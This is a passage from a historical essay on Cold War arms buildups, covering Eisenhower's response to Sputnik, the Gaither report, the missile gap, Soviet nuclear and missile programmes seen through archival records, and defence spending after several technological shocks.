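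In January 1958 Eisenhower also extended the highest national priority to more programmes. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* lists Atlas, Titan, Thor, Jupiter, Polaris, missile defence and several satellites. The ICBM had held this priority alone for a few months in 1955. Now that most of the big technical programmes shared it, it can hardly have given any of them much advantage over the others. Eisenhower himself would decide how many of each missile to buy.

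### What Eisenhower paid for

The Pentagon had planned its FY1959 budget around a $38 billion limit. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records the additions that McElroy brought to Eisenhower on 11 November 1957. They included $150 million for more Thor and Jupiter squadrons, $385 million for Polaris, about $200 million for bomber alert and dispersal, and $100 million for space. Eisenhower said there was "nothing sacrosanct" about $38 billion, but he wanted a budget below $40 billion. He also expected the Pentagon to give up such things as surplus executive aircraft, which he thought could save $600 million.

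On 5 December McElroy proposed asking Congress for another $1.26 billion for FY1958, the current fiscal year. A second *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Eisenhower was thinking hard about "what is the figure that will create confidence". He thought about two-thirds of the supplementary money was more to stabilise public opinion than to meet a real need, and McElroy agreed. If Eisenhower meant only the FY1958 request, two-thirds was about $840 million.

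The remark is unusually good evidence about motive because both men were speaking in private, and neither had anything to gain by admitting that they were spending hundreds of millions of dollars for show. It also makes "pretext" a poor description of Eisenhower's part. He was buying things he thought largely unnecessary because other people were frightened, rather than citing Sputnik to get something he had long wanted.

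Even so, the sums were modest. In January 1958 Eisenhower asked for $39.1 billion in new authority for FY1959 and pointed out that this was only $0.6 billion more than he had requested a year earlier for FY1958. Congress had enacted about $35.3 billion for FY1958. The supplement raised that to $36.6 billion, still almost $2 billion below his original, pre-Sputnik request.

Sputnik therefore changed Congress more than it changed the president. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, had been "trumpeting economy only last summer", as Time observed in November, and was now preparing to investigate the defence programme. Congress had held down spending in the summer of 1957, but in 1958 it voted more money for Minuteman than the administration requested.

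Eisenhower's defence requests for FY1960 and FY1961 were roughly $41 billion each. Outlays on national defence, a wider category that includes the making of nuclear weapons, were $45.4 billion in FY1957, $49.0 billion in FY1959, $48.1 billion in FY1960 and $49.6 billion in FY1961, according to the government's historical budget tables. Outlays rose about 9 per cent over the four years, not much more than inflation, and fell as a share of the economy. By contrast, after the Korean War began, Congress more than tripled the defence budget in a year.

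The U.S. Space Force's statement that funding was "vastly increased" after Sputnik may be fair for some missiles, but it does not describe the defence budget. Poole reports that General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, broke with his own Air Force to support Eisenhower's view that a costly crash effort was unnecessary.

The number of American nuclear warheads grew much faster than the budget, from about 5,500 in 1957 to about 22,000 in 1961. The material for them came largely from plants that Truman's government ordered between 1950 and 1952, years before Sputnik. In *Constraining Overkill*, Rosenberg names two main external causes of the nuclear growth up to 1960: the West's weakness in conventional forces and, after 1949, the threat of Soviet nuclear weapons.

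### The Gaither report

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the National Security Council ordered a study of how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND, organised the panel until he stepped back in September because of illness. More than 90 people worked on the study. The panel had also been asked to consider deterrence, and it made that its main subject. It submitted its report on 7 November, four days after the Soviet Union put a dog into orbit.

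The Gaither Report, which Nitze helped to write, resembles NSC-68. It listed the growing Soviet forces and warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. Unlike NSC-68, it included cost estimates. The measures it ranked highest, protecting bombers and adding missiles, would have cost $19 billion over five years. Shelters and air defences for the population would have cost another $25 billion. In 1961, the peak year, the whole programme would have added almost $12 billion to a defence budget of $38 billion.

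| Main proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise planned ICBMs from 80 to 600 | 130 by April 1958 |
| Raise Thor and Jupiter missiles from 60 to 240 | 180 |
| Bring Polaris forward | Done |
| Have perhaps 500 bombers ready to leave on warning | 480 planned for 1961 |
| Build a radar system to detect missiles | Work at one of three stations |
| Disperse bombers to civilian airfields as well as military ones | Little enthusiasm |
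| Shorten the chain of command under the defence secretary | Largely done by a law of 1958 |
| Build fallout shelters across the country | Refused |

Of these eight proposals, the government adopted three more or less fully (Polaris, the bomber alert and the chain of command) and three in part. The congressional Joint Committee on Defense Production, which reprinted the report in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, therefore overstated the case when it wrote in the foreword that Eisenhower "did not endorse or implement" the recommendations. The committee was using the report to warn against new alarms about Soviet strength, and an ignored report suited that purpose better. But the adoptions do not prove that the report influenced policy. The Navy wanted Polaris early and SAC had already begun its alert, so the panel was often recommending what the services were asking for.

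The clearest refusal concerned the shelters. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records a long debate in January 1958 over a programme costing $22.5 billion. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, said it might save 50 million lives at about $125 a person, the price of a year's car insurance. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought that building shelters would weaken the country's will to retaliate and frighten its allies. Nixon predicted that sending the plan to Congress would produce "an unmitigated mess". Budget officials calculated that the government could afford the panel's most valued measures and still have a surplus over five years, but that adding shelters would create a $19 billion deficit.

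The council decided not to start the shelter programme, and it said that cost had not been the deciding reason. Sputnik had badly frightened the public three months earlier, but this did not persuade the council to build shelters. NSC-68 had also gone unfunded until North Korea invaded the South, but no comparable war followed the Gaither report.

Newspapers obtained the report's main conclusions within weeks of its delivery. Eisenhower refused to publish the text, and the leaks gave his critics an official-sounding source for claims he could not easily answer without revealing secrets.

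### Two agencies and an education law

The clearest new results of Sputnik were civilian or nearly civilian. McElroy wanted a single manager for military space and anti-missile work, and in February 1958 the Pentagon opened the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) that July, and it began work in October. The U.S. Air Force's *An Air Force History* attributes both to the rethinking of space policy after Sputnik.

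Much of what went into NASA and ARPA already existed. NASA took over the government aeronautics laboratories, including the one where Julian Allen had worked out the blunt nose for missiles, along with some 8,000 staff and the Vanguard satellite project. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* quotes Dulles's reply to the first alarm, that the American satellite had been "under orderly development over the past two years". But the government had not been developing a separate civilian space agency. ARPA likewise took over projects the services had begun, but nobody had been about to take those projects away from the services.

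The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Officials had been drafting a scholarship plan in 1957, and a congressional subcommittee had begun hearings on student aid before Sputnik. Earlier bills for federal aid to education had failed because members of Congress fought over segregated schools, church schools and federal control. Supporters of the act openly used Sputnik to get around those disputes, even putting "defense" in the title. Sputnik was a pretext because they already had a bill in mind, and a cause because it gave them the votes to pass it.

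### The missile gap

In December 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have ten ICBMs sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. Analysts had seen some test flights, and they based these numbers on what Soviet factories could probably build if the government made the effort, not on a count of missiles.

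Officials had early reason to doubt the high estimates of Soviet missile strength. At the council meeting of January 1958, Allen Dulles reported that the Soviets had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower, "shooting from the hip", guessed that they were having trouble with the missile. But in February 1960 the estimates still allowed for between 140 and 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. Time's *Defense* (1964) reports a Pentagon forecast of roughly 400 by mid-1963, about twice as many as the United States expected to have.

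Analysts based these estimates on Soviet rocket tests and would have made much the same ones without a satellite. The Soviet government had announced its ICBM on 26 August 1957, to little public alarm in the United States. Sputnik mattered because it made the announcement believable to people without access to intelligence. Anyone with a radio could hear the satellite's signal, which showed that the Soviets had a powerful rocket and made senators' warnings of hundreds more easier to believe.

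Kennedy made a major Senate speech on the missile gap in August 1958 and used the issue against Nixon in 1960. In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), the historian Christopher Preble connects the issue with Kennedy's claim that Eisenhower's tight budgets had endangered the country and also held back growth and jobs. This message suited towns with idle aircraft plants. Kennedy won by fewer than 120,000 votes, a margin so small that almost any issue could have decided the election, and nobody can show that the missile gap did.

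Eisenhower had secret photographs from U-2 aircraft that showed no large missile force, but they covered too little of the Soviet Union to rule one out. On 19 August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a reconnaissance satellite. The following February, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new secretary of defence, told reporters that he saw no missile gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. A month later McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was well ahead.

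### A buildup that outlived its reason

By then Kennedy had enlarged the forces. In March 1961 he increased the planned number of Polaris submarines from 19 to 29 and put half the bombers on ground alert. *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961) explains that he also cancelled two Titan squadrons and postponed a plan to carry Minuteman missiles on trains, in exchange for three more squadrons in underground silos. That raised the planned Minuteman force from Eisenhower's 540 to 600. Kennedy made his largest request in July, when he asked for $3.2 billion, mainly for conventional forces, because of the Berlin crisis, not Sputnik or the missile gap.

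The bigger increase in Minuteman missiles came after the missile gap had disappeared. In the autumn of 1961 McNamara proposed a force of about 1,000, and in 1964 he fixed the total there. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) argues that this number came from bargaining among the White House, McNamara, the Air Force and Congress rather than from a calculation of military need, and that Kennedy's campaign promises made a smaller programme hard to defend. Air Force leaders wanted two or three times as many missiles. The journalist David Halberstam tells a story in which Kennedy's staff argue that 450 missiles would be as effective as 950, and McNamara agrees but says that Congress would murder him if he asked for fewer than 950. The story is second-hand and suspiciously neat, but it fits Ball's evidence.

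For some of the officials who kept building after they knew there was no missile gap, the gap had only ever been an excuse. Before Kennedy's March changes, SAC was already planning on 805 Minutemen by 1964, and its commanders did not drop that goal when the Soviet missiles failed to appear. The evidence that Kennedy and McNamara used the gap as a pretext is weaker. McNamara looked for it when he took office and embarrassed the president by announcing that he could not find it, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were relying on it as a pretext. Kennedy probably believed in some kind of gap in 1958, when the official estimates supported one, though by late 1960 he had less reason to be certain.

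Existing commitments are another, simpler explanation for why the buildup continued after those in charge knew that the danger had been imaginary. By the autumn of 1961 companies had contracts, the Air Force had chosen bases, and Democrats had spent three years telling voters that the country had too few missiles. Admitting the mistake would have removed the reason for the programme but left those commitments in place.

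Historians disagree about how much of the buildup stems from Eisenhower's response in 1957. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), thinks that Eisenhower judged the military balance correctly and rightly resisted a panic, but failed to convince the public that the country was safe. On that reading, belief in a missile gap resulted from a political failure, and Sputnik contributed to the 1961 buildup by giving Eisenhower's opponents an issue he could not take away from them. Peter Roman, in *Eisenhower and the Missile Gap* (1995), focuses more on the growth of the missile programmes under Eisenhower. That emphasis reduces Kennedy's share of responsibility for the buildup, since Polaris, Minuteman and most of the planned launchers were in place before he took office.

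The two views fit together fairly well. Without Sputnik, Eisenhower would still have left his successor Atlas, Titan, Polaris and probably Minuteman, though Polaris would have been later and Atlas smaller. The Soviet ICBM tests would still have produced alarming estimates, and Symington would still have publicised them. In 1956, a similar scare about Soviet bombers had persuaded Congress to add money without any satellite. But the missile issue would have been less likely to last through a whole presidential campaign, and McNamara would have been less likely to find it so hard to stop at 450 or 600 missiles. Sputnik probably added some hundreds of missiles to the Kennedy buildup, on top of a large force the country would have built anyway.

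Bernard Schriever, the general who had led the development of the Atlas missile, never accepted that the missile gap was imaginary. He told Time in 1964 that the Soviets had been at least a year ahead, and that the gap didn't open only because they built missiles more slowly than they could have. By then the United States had the lead, and he worried that Congress would stop the funding once it noticed.

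## Soviet records: whether the other side was reacting or following its own plan

The Soviet Union did build ICBMs more slowly than it could have, as Schriever said, but in 1964 no American could know why. Since the late 1980s, historians have read some of the Soviet documents and talked to people who built the weapons. Their work bears on the larger question of whether Moscow armed because Washington did or would have built much the same weapons anyway. The answer varies by weapon.

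### Stalin and Hiroshima

The Soviet atomic project existed for three years before it became a crash programme. It began on 28 September 1942, when the State Defense Committee's decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) gave the Academy of Sciences until the following April to report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, struggled to find staff during the war. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, puts the staff in early 1945 at about 1,000 or fewer. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the work, asked Stalin for a modest expansion of 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

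On 20 August, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, the State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Beria with power over everything from uranium prospecting to bomb production. No outside body could interfere in the work or ask about it without special permission. Schriever, by contrast, had to fight his way past 42 reviewing authorities. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, some 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

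The end of the war is another possible explanation for the Soviet atomic project's growth after Hiroshima, since peace freed money and labour. Stalin also put far more into rockets, radar and jet engines after 1945, though no comparable event had drawn attention to them. But Germany had already surrendered when Kurchatov and Beria asked for their 400 people, so the request gives a rough idea of how much the project would have grown with peace alone.

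Stalin already knew a good deal about the American bomb from his spies, who had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device in July 1945 and had supplied an expected yield. It is less clear whether he knew that the Americans meant to use the bomb. According to the Carnegie summary of Holloway's book, the spy Klaus Fuchs reported a plan to bomb Japan, but in 2018 Holloway said he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of one. Either way, Stalin had plenty of warning, as Eisenhower did before Sputnik. But Stalin's opinion changed completely once he saw what the bomb did to a city and to Japan's war, whereas Eisenhower's hardly moved after Sputnik.

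Stalin did not expect the Americans to attack. He thought the next big war was 20 or 30 years away, after Germany and Japan had recovered, and he worried more immediately that the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the peace. According to three Soviet memoirs, he said at Potsdam in July, after Truman hinted at a new weapon, that the Soviet project must speed up. If they are right, he had begun to change course before Hiroshima. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, and a public test in the desert might eventually have had a similar effect. Still, the case that Hiroshima changed Soviet policy is stronger than the case that the Soviet atomic test or Sputnik changed American policy.

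After that the programme followed its own timetable. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but in August 1945 nobody knew where the uranium would come from. A search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt, Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Trouble with the first plutonium reactor then delayed the project by a year. The test took place in August 1949, two years later than Kurchatov had first promised but early enough to alarm Americans.

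### Four days after Truman's order

According to the Russian documents, the United States decided to give the hydrogen bomb high priority before the Soviet Union did. York wrote in 1975 that both countries did so at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, which seemed to suggest parallel decisions.

Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb came from espionage. Reports of American work on a superbomb began arriving in 1945, and in 1948 Fuchs supplied papers on the design that Teller then favoured. Goncharov (1996), in *The Race Accelerates*, relates that the government responded by setting up theoretical work, but only for the "testing of existing data". One team studied the American design, which they called the Tube. The other included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov, who devised a different bomb, the Layer Cake, with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. In the summer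 of 1949 the scientists recommended going ahead. Beria was busy with the first atomic test and took no action, even in the five months after it succeeded.

The Soviet record from early 1950 is about as direct as evidence of a reaction gets. Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January, and within four days the Soviet Special Committee was discussing the weapon. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered the production of tritium and work on both bomb designs, with priority for a one-megaton Layer Cake. Beria's covering letter to Stalin, as Holloway describes it, argued that the bomb would be difficult and expensive but that the enemy was going to have one.

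The Soviets were reacting to the American announcement, but they already had a design and a recommendation, so the announcement sped up their programme. How much time it saved is guesswork. Beria would probably have returned to the proposal within a year or two, and the Korean War would have given him a reason. Even so, the sequence weakens one assumption in York's counterfactual, that Moscow would at first have done exactly what it did even if Truman had held back. Without an American announcement, the Soviet programme would probably have started later.

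### What Moscow learned from the fallout

Mike, the first full American hydrogen explosion, had less effect in Moscow than one would expect. A month later, on 2 December 1952, Beria wrote that the Americans appeared to have tested something of the kind and that his scientists must "marshal every effort" on the Layer Cake. The Layer Cake was already behind schedule, its test having been planned first for June 1952 and then for March 1953. The scientists exploded it on 12 August 1953, five months after the revised date, with a force of about 400 kilotons. According to Holloway, a memorandum to Georgy Malenkov, who became premier after Stalin died in March 1953, shows that the Soviets did not know how powerful Mike had been and were not certain it was a fusion bomb.

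This bears on an old dispute about whether the United States gave away the secret of the Teller-Ulam design by testing it. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) suggested in *The H-Bomb* that it had. Fusion fuel burns differently when it is highly compressed, and the proportions of certain isotopes in the fallout reveal the compression. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, told them that compression was the "key to the whole business" and that Soviet scientists would have needed about three years to get from the debris of the Mike test to their own bomb of November 1955. The idea was reasonable, since British scientists did learn the principle from the fallout of the 1955 Soviet test.

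Soviet records published since then fit badly with the idea that fallout from the Mike test led the Soviets to the two-stage bomb. Sakharov had thought of using an atomic explosion to compress the Layer Cake in early 1949, and his colleague Viktor Davidenko was urging the theorists to take up a two-stage bomb in 1952, before Mike. So they could only have learned from fallout that compression worked. They still lacked a way to achieve it, and they pursued the wrong approaches for more than a year after Mike. In November 1953 the government ordered a larger single-stage bomb, which came to nothing. In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sketched a two-stage bomb in which hot gas from an atomic explosion did the compressing. They noted that much of the energy would start out as radiation, which the successful design uses, but they set that phase aside.

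Goncharov worked on the Soviet bomb and has a stake in showing that it was original, but people protecting their reputations do not usually invent wrong turns of this kind. Holloway, who has no such stake, also cites a November 1955 letter in which Kurchatov and others told the party leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the new principle, but thought it likely given the size of the American explosions.

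The American test of 1 March 1954 did speed up Soviet work. The Soviets had just abandoned the Tube after proving that it could not work, and nobody believed a single-stage bomb could produce such a large explosion. That left a two-stage design, and within weeks the theorists saw how to use the radiation. They didn't need the isotopes, because they had nearly run out of other solutions and it was enough to know that somebody had solved the problem. Copying had earlier led them to work for years on the Tube, the same dead end that Ulam's group had recognised at Los Alamos in 1950.

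### Arming in 1950 and 1951

Soviet rearmament in these years appears at first to be a response to American rearmament. Ojserkis gives estimates of Soviet military spending of $13.4 billion in 1949, $15.5 billion in 1950 and $20.1 billion in 1951. The 1951 increase, of almost 30 per cent, was the largest in any year between 1945 and 1970. The Soviets could read the American plans in the newspapers, and from November 1950 they also had a spy, Donald Maclean, running the American desk at the British Foreign Office.

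The timing supports him, with two reservations. Soviet spending was already rising before the Korean War, so only the faster growth needs explaining. Also, the usual manpower figures, 2.8 million in the Soviet forces in 1948 and nearly 6 million in the spring of 1953, cannot alone show how much of the growth came before June 1950.

Evidence on Eastern Europe is better, because a Romanian delegate took notes. The Wilson Center's *Stalin's Conference with East European Delegates* (1951) is a translation of the Romanian report on a meeting in Moscow from 9 to 12 January 1951, when Chinese troops had just driven the Americans out of North Korea. Stalin told the party leaders and defence ministers of five allied countries that they must have modern armies ready within three years. His staff set these targets:

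| Country | Peacetime strength | Wartime strength |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 350,000 | 900,000 |
| Czechoslovakia | 250,000 | 700,000 |
| Romania | 250,000 | 600,000 |
| Hungary | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| Bulgaria | 140,000 | 400,000 |

These were real instructions. The Czechoslovak army grew from 140,000 to 250,000 during 1950 and 1951, which was exactly its peacetime target.

Stalin's reasons are less clear. He opened the conference by saying that the United States could not cope even with a small war in Korea and would be tied down in Asia for two or three years, which he called a very favourable chance for the world revolutionary movement. He is unlikely to have begun this way if he feared American rearmament. When he closed the conference three days later, however, he spoke of danger, saying that the respite was "not for sleeping, but for arming" because imperialists attacked weak countries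 and left strong ones alone. The notes contain nothing about American budgets, though a deadline of two or three years makes sense if he expected the Americans to be much stronger afterwards.

Holloway thinks the American buildup influenced Soviet thinking, and that Stalin began to believe war could break out by about 1954. He also suggests, though he acknowledges this is speculative, that Stalin may have wanted news of the conference to leak, since he suspected the East European parties of harbouring Western spies. West Europeans would then have insisted that the Americans stay focused on Europe, making a wider war in Asia less likely.

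The U.S. Department of Defense's *Dodging Armageddon* goes much further and claims that Stalin was planning to invade Yugoslavia, whose Communist leader, Tito, had broken with him. If so, the satellite armies were part of a plan that had little to do with American rearmament. The Romanian notes give this only slight support. Stalin demanded bombers as well as fighters, because fighters were for defence and bombers for attack, and he named Yugoslavia as one of Bulgaria's enemies, along with Turkey and Greece.

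The American buildup probably explains a good part of the Soviet one, especially the jump in 1951. But the Americans were reacting to an invasion that Stalin had allowed, so he was partly responding to the consequences of his own gamble. Each side then used the other's increase as an argument for its own. The UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a cabinet meeting regarding defence, 25 January 1951* (1951) records that ministers considering a larger defence programme heard that the East European countries had increased their defences by 30 per cent since September.

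### A large rocket and very few of them

The Soviet government approved the R-7 in the same month of 1954 that the American Air Force made Atlas its top development priority. A common cause explains the timing better than imitation does, since both countries had recently learned that a hydrogen bomb could justify the cost of a very long-range rocket.

Moscow also had its own reason to build a long-range missile. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960) records York pointing out that American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from nearby bases, while the Soviets had no such bases and no other means of hitting the United States. The CIA's Herbert Scoville told the same meeting that the Soviets had worked steadily up from the German V-2, first testing it in 1947 and then lengthening its range. That work would naturally have led to a missile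 that could reach America even if nobody had proposed Atlas.

Scoville also explained that the R-7 was so big because its designers settled on its size when the only Soviet hydrogen bomb was the bulky device of 1953. By the time the Soviets tested a lighter one in 1955, it was too late to change the rocket. The Americans had waited for a light warhead and got a smaller missile two years later. The big rocket was excellent for launching satellites, and the Soviet lead in space came largely from the early decision about its size.

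The R-7 was much less useful as a weapon. In memoirs that Time published as *On Soviet Missile Development*, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader from the mid-1950s, recalled that its launch pad was like a huge tabletop, easy to find from aircraft or satellites. He worried that an enemy would destroy the missile before launch. He says he proposed putting missiles in underground shafts, but his engineers rejected the idea, and he overruled them only after his son read in an American journal that the United States was digging silos. Khrushchev plainly enjoyed being right, so his claim to have thought of the idea first deserves some doubt. His admission that it took an American example to get the work started is more believable.

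According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the Soviet Union deployed only four of these ICBMs. The first combat pad, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, was ready on 31 December 1959, the second in April 1960 and the other two in July 1961. The American estimate of September 1961, corrected to remove the missile gap, was still at least double the actual number.

Most of the Soviet effort went into shorter-range missiles. By May 1960 the CIA had counted 25 ICBM firings, compared with hundreds of missiles with a range of about 700 nautical miles, enough to threaten Western Europe. The choice fits what Khrushchev told his generals in December 1959. He wanted to cut the armed forces and rely more on nuclear weapons, and he described what 300 of them would do to France, West Germany and Britain.

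### "Like sausages"

In public Khrushchev gave a different impression. After Sputnik he boasted that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages", a line quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. American analysts had based their high estimates on what Soviet factories could produce if the government made the effort, and Khrushchev was now saying publicly that it was. Nobody could prove him wrong, because information on the production and deployment of Soviet missiles was poor, as Scoville admitted in 1960.

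Under Stalin, Moscow kept quiet about the 1949 test until Truman announced it (Holloway, 1996), but Khrushchev wanted his rockets to frighten people. He had few weapons that could reach the United States, and boasting was an easy way to make up for the shortage. In private he was appalled by nuclear war. He told his son that after his first briefing on the weapons he could not sleep until he decided that nobody could use them. His boasts would have done less harm if Sputnik had not made them believable, and American air force leaders would have wanted more missiles anyway. But he helped to persuade the United States to build a large force to counter a large Soviet force that did not exist.

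For most of the 1950s, the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, its leaders decided to match the American numbers, and their forces grew rapidly through the 1960s and early 1970s. Holloway says the aim was more political than military, because Soviet leaders believed the Americans would not treat them as equals until they had as many missiles. He also sees a strong element of imitation ("They have this, we must have this") in the whole contest, especially on the Soviet side.

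### The missing minutes

Historians of the American buildup can read what Eisenhower murmured to McElroy about spending money to calm the public. Very little comparable evidence is available for Stalin. Kramer (2009), in *Stalin, Soviet Policy, and the Consolidation of a Communist Bloc*, reports that nearly all of Stalin's personal files on foreign policy, military affairs and intelligence remained closed, as did the main archive of the defence ministry. Published decrees show what the government ordered and when, but seldom what objections anyone raised or what other reasons influenced the decision.

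Some judgements about Moscow are therefore much safer than others. The hydrogen bomb order is the best-supported case of a reaction, because Beria cited the American decision in writing as his reason. The case for a reaction to Hiroshima is still strong, but it rests on memoirs and a sudden change in the size of the Soviet programme. The R-7's status as a parallel project is inferred from geography and the technical history. The CIA compiled much of that history and had little information on the years when the Soviets chose the design. The rearmament of 1950 and 1951 is the least certain case, and the one where a record of Soviet debate over the American budget would be most useful, if such a debate ever took place.

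## Comparisons with other shocks, and statistical studies of military spending

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and Sputnik are famous partly because large buildups followed them, or seemed to. Studying only those two events therefore means choosing cases by their outcome. A fairer test includes similar events that people remember less well. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and an ICBM in August 1957, and China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964. All three were technical successes by a Communist rival and became public within about a week.

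### A hydrogen bomb and a shrinking budget

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 intending to cut defence spending. By May he wanted to reduce Truman's planned armed forces from 3.6 million people to about 3.3 million and cut new appropriations by about $5 billion. These figures come from Business Week reports that the economist Valerie Ramey (2016) collected in *Defense News Shocks, 1889–2015*. The Korean armistice followed on 27 July, and the Soviet bomb exploded 16 days later.

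The cuts continued after the test, although for a few weeks it looked as if the test might stop them. On 10 October Business Week published three forecasts of military spending in FY1956: about $50 billion if the government prepared a defence against atomic and hydrogen bombs, $37 billion if the Cold War simply continued, and $30 billion if there was a real settlement with Moscow. At the end of the month the magazine called the Soviet bomb "the turning point". But in December the Pentagon lowered its forecast for FY1955 from about $40 billion to $38 billion, and in FY1956 the services spent $35.6 billion, slightly less than the $37 billion Business Week had forecast if the Cold War simply continued.

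On 30 October 1953 Eisenhower approved the New Look, a strategy that relied more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. His staff had been working on it since the spring, mainly to find a defence the country could afford for decades. The Soviet test had more effect on how he divided the money than on the strategy itself. In 1952 scientists had proposed a chain of warning radars across the Arctic, which he approved in early 1954. Business Week expected the first extra spending on defence against nuclear attack to be no more than $1 billion. The test therefore sped up air defence while the overall defence budget was still falling.

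Unlike in 1950, a war was ending rather than beginning, and defence already took almost 14 per cent of American output, so Eisenhower could pay for radars by shrinking the Army. The United States had also exploded a much larger hydrogen device nine months earlier, which made it easier to react calmly to the Soviet one.

### The same rocket, six weeks earlier

The Soviet ICBM test of August 1957 is the closest this history comes to an experiment. Moscow announced the missile on 26 August, and a rocket of the same family launched Sputnik on 4 October. The August announcement had more military importance because the missile was meant to carry a hydrogen bomb, while the satellite carried a radio transmitter.

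The Pentagon continued its economy drive during the 39 days between the two events, and was still pursuing it on 5 October, when Charles Wilson approved the slower schedule for Atlas and Titan. By the 38th day after Sputnik, his successor had brought Eisenhower a list of additions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress was adjourned from 30 August until January, so its absence does not explain the difference.

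Sputnik differed from the announcement mostly in publicity, since Americans could doubt the announcement but not the satellite. This supports the view that Sputnik had its effect through public pressure, not through what officials learned from it about Soviet rockets.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of Sputnik, however. Sputnik followed the missile announcement, and people who had been unconcerned in August had good reason to reconsider in October, so some of the reaction to Sputnik was a delayed reaction to the ICBM. McElroy also took over as Secretary of Defense that week. He had not spent the summer defending the cuts, and he might have reversed a few of them even without Sputnik.

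### China's bomb and the Sentinel system

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had warned the public on 29 September that a test might be near, so the explosion surprised few people in Washington. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles that year, and China's bomb did not lead him to raise the number.

Almost three years later, on 18 September 1967, McNamara announced Sentinel, a "thin" missile defence costing about $5 billion. He said it would protect the country against the small number of ICBMs that China might have in the 1970s. He spent most of the speech arguing against a larger system, which he said the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to overwhelm. He blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon" for arms races in general.

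By 1967 the Johnson administration faced several pressures to deploy missile interceptors, none of which came from China. The Army had been developing interceptors since the 1950s, the Joint Chiefs wanted to deploy them, and Congress had voted money that McNamara had not spent. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow. A presidential election was 14 months away, and President Johnson had seen the missile gap issue help the Democrats in 1960.

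The system's later history is the best evidence that the Chinese threat was a pretext. In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and kept its radars and interceptors, but changed their main job to protecting American missile silos from a Soviet attack. That change would be hard to explain if the Chinese threat had been the main reason for building the system.

The Chinese threat was real, though. China had fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in October 1966 and tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Citing China also gave McNamara an argument against the much bigger system the Joint Chiefs wanted, because a defence against a few Chinese missiles could be small. So the Chinese bomb was a pretext for having a missile defence at all, and probably one cause of its limited size. It is the clearest pretext of all the cases here, partly because McNamara was so unenthusiastic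 about the system he was announcing.

### Three years before and after

The table below makes the same calculation for every event, using national defence outlays from the federal government's historical tables (White House, 2020). It compares outlays in a starting fiscal year with those three years later. The starting year is the last one that ended before the event, except for Korea, where it is FY1950, which had only five days left when the North invaded. For Sputnik, outlays rose by $2,700 million, or 5.9 per cent, from $45,430 million in FY1957 to $48,130 million in FY1960.

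| Event | Fiscal years | Outlays ($ billion) | Change | Share of GDP | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | 1949 to 1952 | 13.2 to 46.1 | +250% | 4.8% to 12.9% | +169% |
| Korean War, June 1950 | 1950 to 1953 | 13.7 to 52.8 | +285% | 4.9% to 13.8% | +182% |
| Soviet thermonuclear test, August 1953 | 1953 to 1956 | 52.8 to 42.5 | −19% | 13.8% to 9.7% | −30% |
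| Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, August and October 1957 | 1957 to 1960 | 45.4 to 48.1 | +6% | 9.8% to 9.0% | −8% |
| Chinese atomic test, October 1964 | 1964 to 1967 | 54.8 to 71.4 | +30% | 8.3% to 8.5% | +2% |

The money figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the GDP shares fall whenever the economy grows faster than the defence budget. The shares also differ between editions of the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* because statisticians have revised their estimates of GDP. The older edition puts the FY1953 share at 14.2 per cent, but none of these problems changes the ranking.

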